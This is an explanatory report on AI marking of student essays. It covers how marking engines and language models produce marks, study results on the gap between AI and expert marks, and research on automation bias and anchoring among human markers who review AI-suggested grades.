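# AI marking of student work: automation bias, academic judgement and student engagement

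## How AI marks student work and what academic judgement means

AI marking, which American writers call AI grading, is the use of artificial intelligence to produce marks, comments or both on student work, whether or not a person reviews them. It is older than the chatbots that made it familiar. Watkins, in *What We Give Up When We Let AI Decide*, dates the use of machine learning in assessment back forty years, and essay-scoring software is established in two large international tests, the Graduate Record Examination and the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, have widened the practice. A teacher can now paste almost any essay and the marking criteria into a chatbot and get back a mark and several paragraphs of feedback.

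Schools and universities that allow AI marking usually promise that a person will check the result, an arrangement called "human in the loop". The value of that promise depends on how markers work without AI.

### One essay, marked by people

For a history essay at A-level, the exam that English students sit at about eighteen, examiners write the marking criteria (also called a rubric or mark scheme) before any student sees the question. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, Williamson distinguishes three kinds of scheme. An objective scheme gives the one right answer. A points-based scheme lists the elements that earn credit. Essays usually need a levels-based scheme, which describes several levels of performance and gives a range of marks for each.

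The next step is standardisation, in which markers train on the scheme until their marks agree with those of the principal examiner, the senior person whose mark serves as the reference. Then one of them reads the essay, decides which level description fits it best and chooses a mark within that level, perhaps 17 in a range from 16 to 20. The exam board may monitor her marks statistically and send some scripts to a colleague. It doesn't have the time or money to mark every script twice, so one person's reading determines the mark for most essays.

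University coursework is marked in much the same way, except that the marker has often taught the student and also writes comments. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* compared human and AI marks on psychology exams at three British universities, and the human markers in its sample wrote 100 to 200 words on average. A colleague then moderates the marks by checking a sample of them, or by comparing one marker with another, to keep standards consistent.

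### What the marker adds to the criteria

Suto and Greatorex, whose work Williamson draws on, studied how examiners mark scripts. For a one-word answer, examiners mostly match what is on the answer line against the mark scheme. This takes little expertise, because experts have already done the thinking in writing the question and the scheme. For an essay, examiners evaluate the meaning, structure, accuracy and logic, using their knowledge of the subject and their experience of teaching and marking. Most of the expert work on an essay therefore happens during marking.

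That work is usually called academic judgement, meaning an expert's reasoned view of the quality of a piece of work. (In English law the term also covers a category of decision that the student complaints body may not reopen.) Written criteria guide this view but don't determine it. If a level description asks for "a sustained argument", the marker has to decide whether a particular argument on a particular topic is sustained. Markers seem to do this partly by comparing the essay with a mental picture of each level, which the written scheme does not contain. Two competent markers can therefore legitimately disagree, so an essay has a range of defensible marks, unlike a multiple-choice question, which has one correct answer. Treating the principal examiner's mark as definitive is a practical convention.

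Williamson thinks that no current AI system can exercise academic judgement. She defines it, philosophically, as a cognitive activity directed at the product of somebody else's cognitive activity, and she holds that today's AI lacks the cognition. OPRAISE similarly distinguishes markers who reason from systems that predict statistically. This distinction is not clear-cut. Some psychologists argue that a marker's slow deliberation is really made up of quick intuitions, and no marker can fully explain how they arrived at a mark of 17. Philosophers also disagree about whether a good enough model of understanding would amount to understanding. In practice, it matters more whether an expert has formed a view of the essay before the mark stands, and that can be established without settling the philosophical questions.

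### The same essay, marked by a machine

Most English exam scripts are handwritten, so software must first turn the scanned page into text. Recognition tools that use language models can introduce errors by replacing a rare word with a common one or correcting a student's mistake. The marking system then receives a tidier essay than the student wrote.

The simplest marking engine applies a rule: one mark for "oxygen", none for anything else, with a list of the misspellings that examiners have agreed to accept. No such rule will mark an essay. Older essay engines work from measured features of the text instead, in three steps:

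1. People mark a stock of essays, usually on the same question.
2. Software measures features of each essay, such as its length and the complexity of its vocabulary (there may be more than a thousand), and a statistical procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the human marks.
3. The engine measures the same features in a new essay and combines them, using those weights, into a predicted mark.

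This type of engine gives the same essay the same mark every time, and in the simpler versions an expert can work out how each feature affected the mark. Developers have mostly built such engines to mark short pieces of around 300 words, and to score the quality of the writing more than its content. They also face a temptation to include length as a feature, because it can bring the engine's marks closer to human marks even though length is not a merit in itself.

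With a large language model, the user supplies the question, the criteria, the essay and perhaps a few marked examples. The model generates a reply containing the mark and comments piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. Human expertise enters only through the criteria and the instructions. Nobody, including the people who built the model, can readily trace how the essay led to a particular mark, and a second request may produce a different one. In practice, marks can be consistent. When OPRAISE had three models re-mark 100 essays over five days, two almost always repeated their marks and the third did so 84 per cent of the time. The models' agreement with expert markers, which is separate from their consistency, varied between universities.

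Developers can also combine the two approaches by training a language model further on essays that people have marked. Exam boards in England have reason to want to skip that stage. They write new questions for each session and rarely try them out in advance, so they seldom have marked answers from which to build an engine. A general system could mark any question without needing those answers.

### Four roles for AI

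Whichever system an institution chooses, it must also decide what the human marker will still do. The lightest use of AI is to check human marks. A person and the AI mark the essay separately, and another reader looks at it if their marks differ widely. AQA, England's biggest exam board, planned a similar trial to compare AI marks with those of senior markers on GCSE and A-level papers, according to Tes' *Majority of teachers need AI training to boost confidence*.

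AI can also assist the marker, who still decides every mark. It might sort essays so that difficult ones reach experienced staff early, or expand a marker's brief notes into fuller comments. Watkins gives the example of Gradescope, a tool that scans handwritten answers and organises them for the marker. He calls this the automation of logistics and contrasts it with generative AI, which he says "does the thinking for you".

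When AI is the primary marker, it marks everything and people review a sample of the results, the overall distribution of marks, or the essays that the software flags as uncertain. When AI is the sole marker, no one reviews its marks. Ofqual's rules do not allow sole marking by AI in the qualifications it regulates, and the staff and students OPRAISE consulted did not endorse it either.

A common arrangement falls between these roles. The software suggests a mark, and the marker accepts or changes it. But if she approves the suggestions without forming her own view, the AI has become the primary marker, even if the policy document calls it an assistant. Williamson cites a legal scholar, Tjong Tjin Tai, for the same point that the AI makes the decision whenever a human accepts its output without challenging it.

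### Who uses AI to mark, and why

The share of American teachers who use AI for work rose from 34 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2025, according to survey data reported in Langreo's (2026) *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*. Few teachers use it for marking. Ipsos polled 545 American teachers in April and May 2026 for its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026). Of the 62 per cent who had used AI in their work, 15 per cent had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9 per cent of all those polled. Similarly, eight in ten of the 1,033 British teachers in a June 2026 YouGov poll used AI, but only 8 per cent of those users marked or graded with it, according to Kenney's *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked', study suggests*. Nearly five times as many used it to write pupil reports.

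Neither poll cleanly separates marks from comments. Ipsos combined grading and written feedback in one answer, while the YouGov figure covers marking and grading and may leave out teachers who use AI only for comments. Wespieser, in *From novelty to normal*, reports that 46 per cent of the AI users in a large panel of teachers in England had used it for marking, a much higher figure than in either poll. The same article concludes that most use is outside marking, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the other polls, so it deserves little weight until somebody explains it. All these figures are self-reported, and some teachers may be reluctant to admit to using AI in this way.

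These polls cover school teachers. Watkins gives examples of university staff marking with AI, but no count of how many do. In one example, Panos Ipeirotis, who teaches a course that requires students to use AI, had an AI voice agent conduct oral exams and three models grade the transcripts, for about 15 dollars. He also reviewed the transcripts himself.

Many teachers who mark with AI have no rules to follow. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 58 per cent of the 2,069 American public school teachers Gallup surveyed in early 2026 had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those with guidance on grading, 36 per cent said it encouraged them to use AI and 10 per cent said it discouraged them, which was the highest rate of discouragement for any task in the survey.

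Teachers most readily cite workload as a reason to use AI marking. All the teachers interviewed for Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool*, an article friendly to the product, welcomed the time it saved. Exam boards also want faster and cheaper marking, since they must find enough qualified markers for a few busy weeks. Consistency is another attraction, because human markers differ and a second set of marks can show where. OPRAISE argues that students who see little of their tutors could get feedback more often, and that staff could spend the time saved on small groups and oral exams.

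These are good reasons, but AI marking saves less time the more people check it. Williamson observes that if a person reviews every AI mark, the efficiency gain disappears. An institution that wants to save time has to let its markers do less than they did before, so it matters a great deal how people behave when they check a machine's work quickly.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking and reasoning for oneself, even when the recommendation is wrong. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) starts from this definition. The errors can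 be of commission, where a person follows a wrong prompt, such as a marker who approves an inflated mark, or of omission, where a person misses something because no prompt appeared, such as a marker who overlooks an invented quotation because the software did not flag it.

An experiment in *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows both. Eighty students performed a simulated flight-monitoring task, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka told those with the aid that it could be wrong but that their other instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students using it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and students followed it about four times. Yet the students with the aid did better over the whole task, with about 89 correct responses compared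 with 84. People can therefore show automation bias even when an aid improves their average performance.

Those students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 81 per cent when the true figure was 94. They relied on it without much trusting it, which fits the view that automation bias is a way of saving effort. Other researchers attribute the bias to excessive trust. Jovchevski and colleagues allow for both explanations by distinguishing a weak form, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and defer anyway. In marking, that evidence is the essay. A marker showing the weak form may approve the software's mark of 68 without reading the essay. A marker showing the strong form may read it, think it worth 58, and still approve the 68, assuming that the software had picked up something they missed. Jovchevski and colleagues would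 not blame bias for such errors when an employer has set an unreasonable workload. Some people instead discount a machine's advice too heavily after seeing it make a mistake.

Anchoring is a simpler effect, in which a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimate towards it. The number can come from any source. For example, a second marker who sees a colleague's 62 in the margin may drift towards 62. Automation bias requires a machine that the person trusts or relies on, but it can occur without a number, as when a marker adopts an AI's comment that an essay "lacks evidence" without looking for the evidence. A mark suggested by an AI system can produce both effects. Warning the marker that the software is unreliable may make her rely on it less, but the mark she has seen can still anchor her estimate.

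## Where AI marks depart from expert marks

A reviewer could find and correct wrong AI marks with a quick check if errors were rare and obvious. The fullest evidence on where AI makes errors in marking university essays comes from OPRAISE, which tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, all on general sale in spring 2026.

### The OPRAISE results

The project gathered 761 psychology essays from 125 student volunteers at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. The students had submitted the essays for formal assessment between 2022 and 2025, so each already had a moderated mark out of 100. The researchers used each of the three models to mark the essays, then averaged the three marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The table compares this average with the human marks.

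| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The bands are the UK degree classes. A First is 70 or above, an upper second (2:1) is 60 to 69, a lower second (2:2) is 50 to 59, and a Third is 40 to 49. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures the agreement between two sets of marks, corrected for chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of ten marks counts four times as much as a gap of five. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Rank correlation measures how similarly the AI and the markers ordered the essays from worst to best.

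At Manchester Metropolitan, the AI put about two essays in three in a different band from the markers. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the researchers suspect the range of grades explains the differences between universities. Grades varied least at Cambridge, where students wrote every essay in an exam hall, and most at Manchester Metropolitan, where every essay was coursework. The range of grades can't be the whole explanation, because a narrow range usually makes essays harder to rank, even though it makes it easier to come within a few marks of the right answer, and the models ranked the Cambridge essays best. According to *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), agreement differed between institutions even among essays in the same grade bands. That paper's design and findings resemble OPRAISE's so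 closely that the two may not be independent evidence. Still, no university can safely assume that an accuracy figure from elsewhere will apply to its own students.

The researchers also tuned the system on some of the essays that they used to test it. They tried 27 prompts on each model, varying how much of the marking criteria it was given, what it was told about the usual spread of marks, and how it was to reach a mark. They used 153 of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model and to set the weights in the average. They then reported results for all 761 essays, about a fifth of which had therefore helped to tune the system. This would tend to raise the reported agreement with expert marks, so it can't explain why agreement was only moderate. The effect is probably small, because the other 608 essays played no part in the tuning. A lecturer who pastes essays into a chatbot without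 any tuning should probably expect somewhat lower agreement.

### Strong and weak essays move to the middle

Every model in OPRAISE compressed marks towards the middle of the scale. On average, the AI gave several marks fewer to essays that human markers had given 75, and several more to essays they had given 50. AI and human marks matched on average in the upper 50s to low 60s. On the study's compression score, 1 means that the AI's marks are as spread out as the human ones. Scores ranged from 0.47, for Gemini at Cambridge, to 0.82, for Claude at Nottingham.

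If the compression score works as a simple ratio around a centre of 60, a score of 0.47 roughly halves each essay's distance from 60. A strong essay worth 75 would receive 67 and lose its First, while a weak one worth 50, on the edge of a Third, would receive 55 and look like an ordinary 2:2. At 0.82 they would receive about 72 and 52, and both would keep their bands. Actual marks scatter around these figures because the models also order essays differently from people. Some of OPRAISE's prompts described the compression and instructed the models to correct for it, but it remained.

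Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found a more severe version in 50 first-year bioscience essays. They used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, each under four prompting conditions. The human mean was 66.1, and the AI means ranged from 3.6 marks below it to 7.3 above. The differences on individual essays were much larger, ranging from 24 marks below the human mark to 21 above. The researchers' statistical model predicted that the AI would give about 16 marks more than the human to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 13 fewer to one with a human mark of 80. The AI marks would then be about 66 and 67, reducing a 30-mark gap to about one mark. These predictions are rough because few essays in the sample were near either extreme.

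Some of this pattern would appear even if the second marker were human. A mark of 80 is more likely than most to be generous, so a colleague marking the same essay afresh will on average give less. The reverse is true of a mark of 50. Kay and colleagues had only one human mark for each essay, so their gaps at the extremes overstate the AI's error. But a second human's marks would normally be about as spread out as the first's, and the AI's overall marks were less spread out under every condition. The AI therefore did compress the range of marks, though the size of the effect on any one essay is uncertain.

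The cause is less clear. Kay and colleagues suspect the wording of marking criteria, which often separate the top levels only by words such as "excellent" and "outstanding". An experienced marker has learned what those words mean on her course, while the model has little beyond the words themselves. This explanation is plausible, but showing the models how people had marked other essays helped only modestly and inconsistently. The researchers suggest writing more concrete criteria but did not test this.

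The shortage of top marks is not new, and it can occur alongside harsh marking. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes how researchers at the testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 American school essays from 1 to 6. Human raters gave 732 sixes and an average score of 3.7, while GPT-4o gave three sixes and an average of 2.8. It scored Asian American students' essays about 1.1 points lower than the human raters did, and those of white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower. The researchers could not explain the difference. The Asian American students had written the strongest essays on average, so part of the difference may be because the shortage of sixes affected them more.

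### Length, vocabulary and style

In OPRAISE, AI marks rose with an essay's length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and number of links between ideas. Vocabulary had the strongest correlation with the combined AI mark, though it was only small to medium. Human marks had almost no relationship with any of these features. The correlation does not prove that vocabulary itself earned the marks, because students with a wide vocabulary may also argue better. But if that fully explained the correlation, human marks should have risen with vocabulary too.

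Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether writing style affects AI marks. They wrote good answers to 20 essay questions, then made three versions of each with the same content. One had grammatical errors, one was in informal English, and one used phrasing typical of people who learned English as a second language. They told two openly available models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, to mark every version out of ten and ignore grammar and style. Informal English lowered essay marks by 1.9 with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.9. The same changes made little difference to marks for answers in mathematics and programming.

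These models are older than OPRAISE's, and real students did not write the answers, so the size of the penalty may not carry over to coursework. Many marking criteria reward clear expression, and some deduction would be fair under those. But the instructions in this experiment ruled out deductions for style, and the models deducted marks anyway. So a university can't assume that telling a model to ignore style will protect students who write good arguments in plain or unidiomatic English.

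### Why the type of task matters

AI marking has done much better on other kinds of work. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to mark handwritten midterm papers in a computer graphics course at a Saudi university. On the 20 papers that AlGhamdi also marked, human and AI totals correlated at 0.97. The AI's totals were on average 0.68 marks higher, on an exam worth 20 marks.

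The correlation is impressive, but correlation ignores any constant difference, so an AI that gave everybody two extra marks could still have a perfect correlation of 1. The sample was also small, and the only human marker was AlGhamdi, who taught the course. AlGhamdi marked without seeing the AI's marks, but then compared the two sets and revised seven AI marks and eleven human ones before calculating the statistics. Eight of the human revisions changed the mark to match the AI's. The raw agreement must have been lower, though probably not by much, since the revisions affected only 18 of 440 marks.

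The exam also mixed several kinds of question. Agreement was 0.98 on multiple-choice questions, 0.73 on short written answers and 0.65 on questions that asked students to evaluate competing arguments, using the same kind of weighted kappa as OPRAISE's. It fell to 0.26 and 0.15 on two questions about screen refresh rates, where Claude tended to give credit for correct definitions even when the student hadn't used them to answer the question. On another question, Claude treated the right vocabulary as evidence of understanding when a student described what some image maps looked like without explaining what their values meant.

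*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human marks on different types of physics work, using five models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The rank correlation between AI and human marks was above 0.6 on structured questions, above 0.83 on graphs that students had produced with code, and close to zero on essays. The essay sample consisted of 55 scripts of five short essays each, so a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.27, which would still be poor. The structured answers came from earlier AI models instead of students, which complicates the comparison.

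The essay results also show that an apparent improvement can mislead. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the models sample essays with their marks, the AI's average mark moved close to the human average, but the models ranked the essays no better than before.

This fits Suto and Greatorex's work on examiners, who need far more judgement to mark essays than to mark short answers. A vendor's accuracy figure from short answers or mixed exams is therefore poor evidence of how accurately its tool marks essays.

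### Why consistency does not show that marks are right

The models in OPRAISE nearly always gave the same marks when asked again. This consistency is an advantage over a tired human marker, but a system that undervalues original arguments will do so on every run. AlGhamdi had Claude mark a separate set of 15 papers twice, a week apart. The two sets of totals correlated at 0.96, and both averaged more than a mark above the human totals.

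Models from different companies may well make the same mistakes, because developers train them on much the same kinds of text. Agreement between them may therefore not mean that their marks are accurate. In OPRAISE, every pair of models agreed with a QWK above 0.74, well above the models' combined agreement with human markers at any of the three universities. At least two of the three models chose the same degree band for over 99 per cent of the essays. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* reports that the models agreed most with one another at the institution where they were least accurate.

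For the same reason, averaging several models may not help. If three markers are each typically wrong by six marks, in unrelated directions, their errors partly cancel and the average is typically wrong by about 3.5 marks (six divided by the square root of three). But if all three overrate the same essay by six marks, so does their average. OPRAISE's weighted average therefore still pulled marks towards the middle.

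*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found poor agreement between Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-oss-120b on 180 graduate reading reports. Marks also shifted when the researchers left earlier reports in the same conversation. Reviewers can treat disagreement between models as a sign that a mark may be wrong, but comparing models won't reveal an error they share.

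Shared errors are also hard to spot in a class's results. A 66 for an essay worth 75 looks reasonable on its own, and the class average may be normal because inflated and deflated marks cancel out. A reviewer who checked the distribution could tell that the marks were squeezed into too narrow a range only if they knew how widely the marks should spread. Even this check would miss the errors in an example from Yeadon and colleagues, in which five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker awards the same marks in reverse order. The average and spread are right, but four of the five students have the wrong mark.

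### Human markers disagree too

Supporters of AI marking can fairly object that these studies treat human marks as correct, even though human markers also disagree with each other. OPRAISE describes agreement between two human markers of essays as "often moderate", but gives no figure. It reports that the AI agreed with markers at Cambridge about as much as two people would be expected to agree, and agreed less with markers at the other two universities.

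The most direct comparison, *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026), supports the reply. It used scripts from the exams that English students take at about sixteen, each marked by two examiners. It tested models newer than OPRAISE's, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On English essays, the models agreed with an examiner more closely than the two examiners agreed with each other. The examiners agreed much less on these essays than on science and mathematics answers. Some models consistently marked harshly, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were among the most neutral.

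This result deserves weight, although it rests on eight questions and on school essays, not university ones. A model can also exceed the agreement between two examiners and still make many errors. Suppose two examiners' marks correlate at 0.5 because each examiner adds independent errors to the mark the essay deserves. A marker who made no errors would correlate with each of them at about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. The same reasoning favours the AI in OPRAISE, since even a perfect marker could not reach a QWK of 1 against fallible human marks.

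Human and AI errors also add up differently over a degree. A student has many markers, some generous and some severe, so their errors partly cancel out in the final average. If one model marked every module, it would compress the range of marks each time. A student who deserved 75 throughout might receive 67 to 72 in each module and graduate with a 2:1. A university would need to weigh this compression against the human inconsistency that AI could reduce, but the studies so far have not measured both on the same university essays.

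### What a reviewer would have to catch

Sending a reviewer only the doubtful cases saves her time but could miss much of the weak work. Teaching assistants gave a B or lower to 29 of the 180 reading reports studied by Zhou and colleagues. A reviewer who read only the 40 per cent of reports that the AI ranked lowest would have seen between 31 and 55 per cent of those 29, depending on the model and the run. A random selection of the same size would have included about 40 per cent of them.

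Sending more work to human markers catches more AI marking errors but saves less time. AlGhamdi told Claude to flag any paper within two marks of a grade boundary, along with other unclear cases, and it flagged 46 of the 60 papers it marked. The same article describes a trial by Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, who used GPT-5 on a calculus exam in Zürich and accepted its marks only where a statistical filter indicated high confidence. Agreement with human markers improved considerably, but people still had to mark about 70 per cent of the items.

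A filter for marking errors can be tuned against the right answers to calculus questions, but essays have no equivalent answers to check against. If an essay that deserves 75 and a fluent essay with a thin argument both receive 67, a reviewer can tell them apart only by reading both closely enough to form her own view, and then trusting that view over the AI's mark.

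## What a suggested mark does to the marker's own judgement

Suppose a marker would give an essay 75 on her own, but her screen already shows a suggested mark of 67. She can change it, and her university relies on her to do so whenever the software is wrong. The suggestion can still affect how she reads the essay, what she does when she has doubts, and how much she feels the decision is hers.

### How a suggestion displaces a judgement

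She starts at the suggested 67 and considers whether to move, instead of working out a mark from the essay and the level descriptions. This is anchoring, and Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that it can happen even with an irrelevant number. A suggested mark is more persuasive because it may well be right.

The suggestion also narrows what she looks for. A mark of 67 is an upper second, so the obvious check is whether the essay fits the description of an upper second. Even an essay that deserves a first usually will, more or less, because it meets most of the same criteria. Once she sees that the description fits, she has little reason to try the description of a first. If the software has also written comments, she may focus on the paragraphs they mention and pass over an original point that they leave out. This is an inference from how levels-based mark schemes work. The marking experiments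 described below measured the marks people gave, not what they noticed while reading.

Disagreeing with a suggested mark also takes more work than agreeing. A marker can approve a 67 with a click, but to change it to 75 she has to reread enough of the essay to be sure, settle on a different number, and perhaps rewrite the comments to match. If that takes four minutes an essay, challenging every mark in a pile of 150 would add ten hours. She has to do that extra work herself, whereas a wrong mark harms the student, who may never find out.

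Finally, a suggested mark blurs responsibility for the grade. If she gives 75, she must defend it when a moderator queries it, but if she leaves the mark at 67, she can point to the software, and the people who bought the software can point to her. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, argue that when it is unclear who is responsible for a grade, teachers may accept the suggestion passively or disengage altogether. A conscientious marker could be influenced in all these ways and still believe that the mark was entirely her own.

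### Measuring the pull of a suggested mark

Psychologists who study how people use advice measure its pull with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The initial mark is the one the marker gives before she sees the advice. If she first gave 75, then saw a suggested mark of 67 and settled on 71, the weight is (71 − 75) / (67 − 75), which is 0.5, because she moved halfway to the suggestion. A weight of 0 means she ignored the suggestion, and 1 means she adopted it. In this example, any weight above 0.625 takes the final mark below 70, the threshold for a First.

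*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values from earlier research. On average, people move about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice. One group found that people moved about 45 per cent of the way when the advice came from an algorithm, and another found about 54 per cent among general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk.

A marker can be right to give the software's mark a high weight if the software is accurate. Suppose the marker's errors are unrelated to the software's, and neither consistently marks too high or too low. The most accurate weighted average of the two marks then gives the software's mark a weight of h² / (h² + a²), where h is the typical size of the marker's errors and a is the typical size of the software's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is a half. If the marker is typically wrong by five marks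 and the software by eight, it is 25/89, or about 0.28. If those error sizes are swapped, it is about 0.72.

However, OPRAISE found that the AI's errors tend to pull marks towards the middle of the scale. A marker who moves halfway to every suggestion therefore carries half of that error into her marks, even if she judged the essays well herself.

The ratio is also undefined when the initial mark equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. A marker who thought 66, saw 67 and gave 70 would have a weight of 4. Researchers often trim such values to fit between 0 and 1, which can distort the average.

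The main difficulty for a university is that the calculation needs an initial mark, given before the marker sees the software's suggestion. Software that shows its suggestion at the start records only that suggestion and the final mark. If the two match for 95 per cent of essays, the university cannot tell from the records whether the software is very accurate or the markers are approving whatever it suggests.

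### Pathologists who judged twice

Rosbach and colleagues did collect initial judgements, from 28 pathology experts, over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI system. About half of the predictions were highly accurate, and many of the others were far from correct. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit. The task is like essay marking in some ways, as experts make a quick overall estimate on a scale up to 100 and often disagree.

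The AI helped on average. The experts' typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate had 0.55.

The AI also led experts into new errors. Laboratories need to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25 per cent of a sample, because one common genetic test is unreliable below that level. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, an expert changed their answer to agree with the AI about whether the sample met this threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7 per cent of all assessments made with AI. The rate would be higher if it were calculated only from the cases where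 this error could occur, which are those where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

However, no group did the second round without AI. Experts who look again after two weeks will change some answers anyway, so the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. A second look may also bring an estimate closer to the truth, and so closer to the AI's prediction where that was accurate, which would inflate the 0.44. This can't easily explain the whole effect, because the experts also moved towards poor predictions, though less strongly.

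### Second markers who could see the first mark

Exam researchers met the same problem long before AI, when one examiner checked another's work. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark photocopies of 200 scripts from the GCE, the family of exams that includes A-levels. Murphy had removed the first examiner's marks and comments from half of the scripts. On those scripts, the gap between the first and second marks was roughly twice as large as on the scripts that still showed them.

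A second mark can cancel out some of the first marker's errors only if the second marker judges independently. *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE*, published by England's Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, compared double marking with single marking. When second markers could see the first examiner's annotations, double marking produced a tiny gain in consistency in English and none in business studies. Only one examiner across the two subjects became significantly more reliable, fewer than when the scripts had no annotations. The report suggests that the annotations drew second markers towards the first mark.

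Two examiners may also agree more closely because the second reads the first one's notes and sees something in the script that she would have missed. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* raises the less favourable possibility that the first examiner's marks simply influence the second's. Both may happen at once, and the second mark is not an independent check in either case.

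There can be good reasons to leave a first mark alone. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* describes a procedure for reviewing disputed exam marks in which the reviewer's mark replaces the original only if the two differ by more than a set amount, such as three marks. The rule is meant to avoid swapping one legitimate mark for another, which is sensible when a trained examiner has judged the script. If software produced the first mark, the same rule would preserve a mark given without any expert judgement.

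These studies also affect how an institution should evaluate an AI tool. If markers see the AI's suggestions before they decide, close agreement between their final marks and the AI's is poor evidence that the AI is accurate, because the suggestions may have caused the agreement. For example, AlGhamdi changed eight marks to match Claude's, and those changes may have been corrections or drift towards Claude's suggestions.

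### The Greek experiment

Murphy's examiners were influenced by a colleague. Goulas and colleagues tested whether teachers correct a wrong mark less when they believe it came from AI. They recruited 1,339 teachers from schools across Greece, with an average of about 20 years' experience, for a short online survey. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed whether each of the five parts of the answer was correct, so the teacher could easily work out the fair mark.

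The suggested mark of 5 was always wrong by three points. For some teachers, chosen at random, four parts of the answer were correct and the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one part was correct and the fair mark was 2, so the 5 was too generous. The researchers also told some teachers, again chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair mark, so a teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

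| Suggested 5/10 was | Said to come from | Fair mark | Average gap left | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | Colleague | 8 | 1.38 | 54% |
| Too harsh | AI | 8 | 1.58 | 47% |
| Too generous | Colleague | 2 | 1.93 | 36% |
| Too generous | AI | 2 | 1.81 | 40% |

The last column shows the reduction in the gap as a share of the original three points. Even with the answers already checked for them, teachers on average removed only about half of a harsh error and less than half of a generous one.

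These averages could come from very different behaviour. A gap of 1.38 would result if every teacher raised the 5 to about 6.6, but also if a little under half kept the 5 and the rest gave 8. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* therefore describes the result loosely when it reports a fall in the "likelihood of correction". The study's main outcome was the size of the remaining gap, not the number of teachers who made a correction.

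#### What the 22 per cent means

The researchers' main finding is that the gap was 22 per cent larger when teachers thought a harsh mark came from AI. The two averages in the table differ by only 0.20, about 14 per cent of 1.38. The 22 per cent comes from an estimate of 0.30, which adjusts for teachers' subject, county and characteristics such as age, education and how generously they marked a practice exercise. This adjustment is legitimate because random assignment never makes groups exactly alike. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with quite a small effect or a fairly large one. On a paper marked out of 100, a difference of 0.20 to 0.30 would be equivalent to two or three marks.

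For generous errors, the label made no clear difference. Teachers left a slightly smaller gap when the mark came from AI, but the interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect did differ significantly between harsh and generous marks when they analysed all the teachers together.

Teachers left larger gaps when the suggested mark was too generous than when it was too harsh, whether it was labelled as a colleague's or as AI's. Goulas and colleagues write that lenient AI grades "face a much higher bar", but teachers still let more of the error stand with lenient AI grades than with harsh ones. With harsh and generous cases weighted equally, the average gap was 1.66 for marks from a colleague and 1.70 for marks from AI. So the AI label did not make teachers much worse at correcting marks overall,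 but it did make a difference when the mark was too low.

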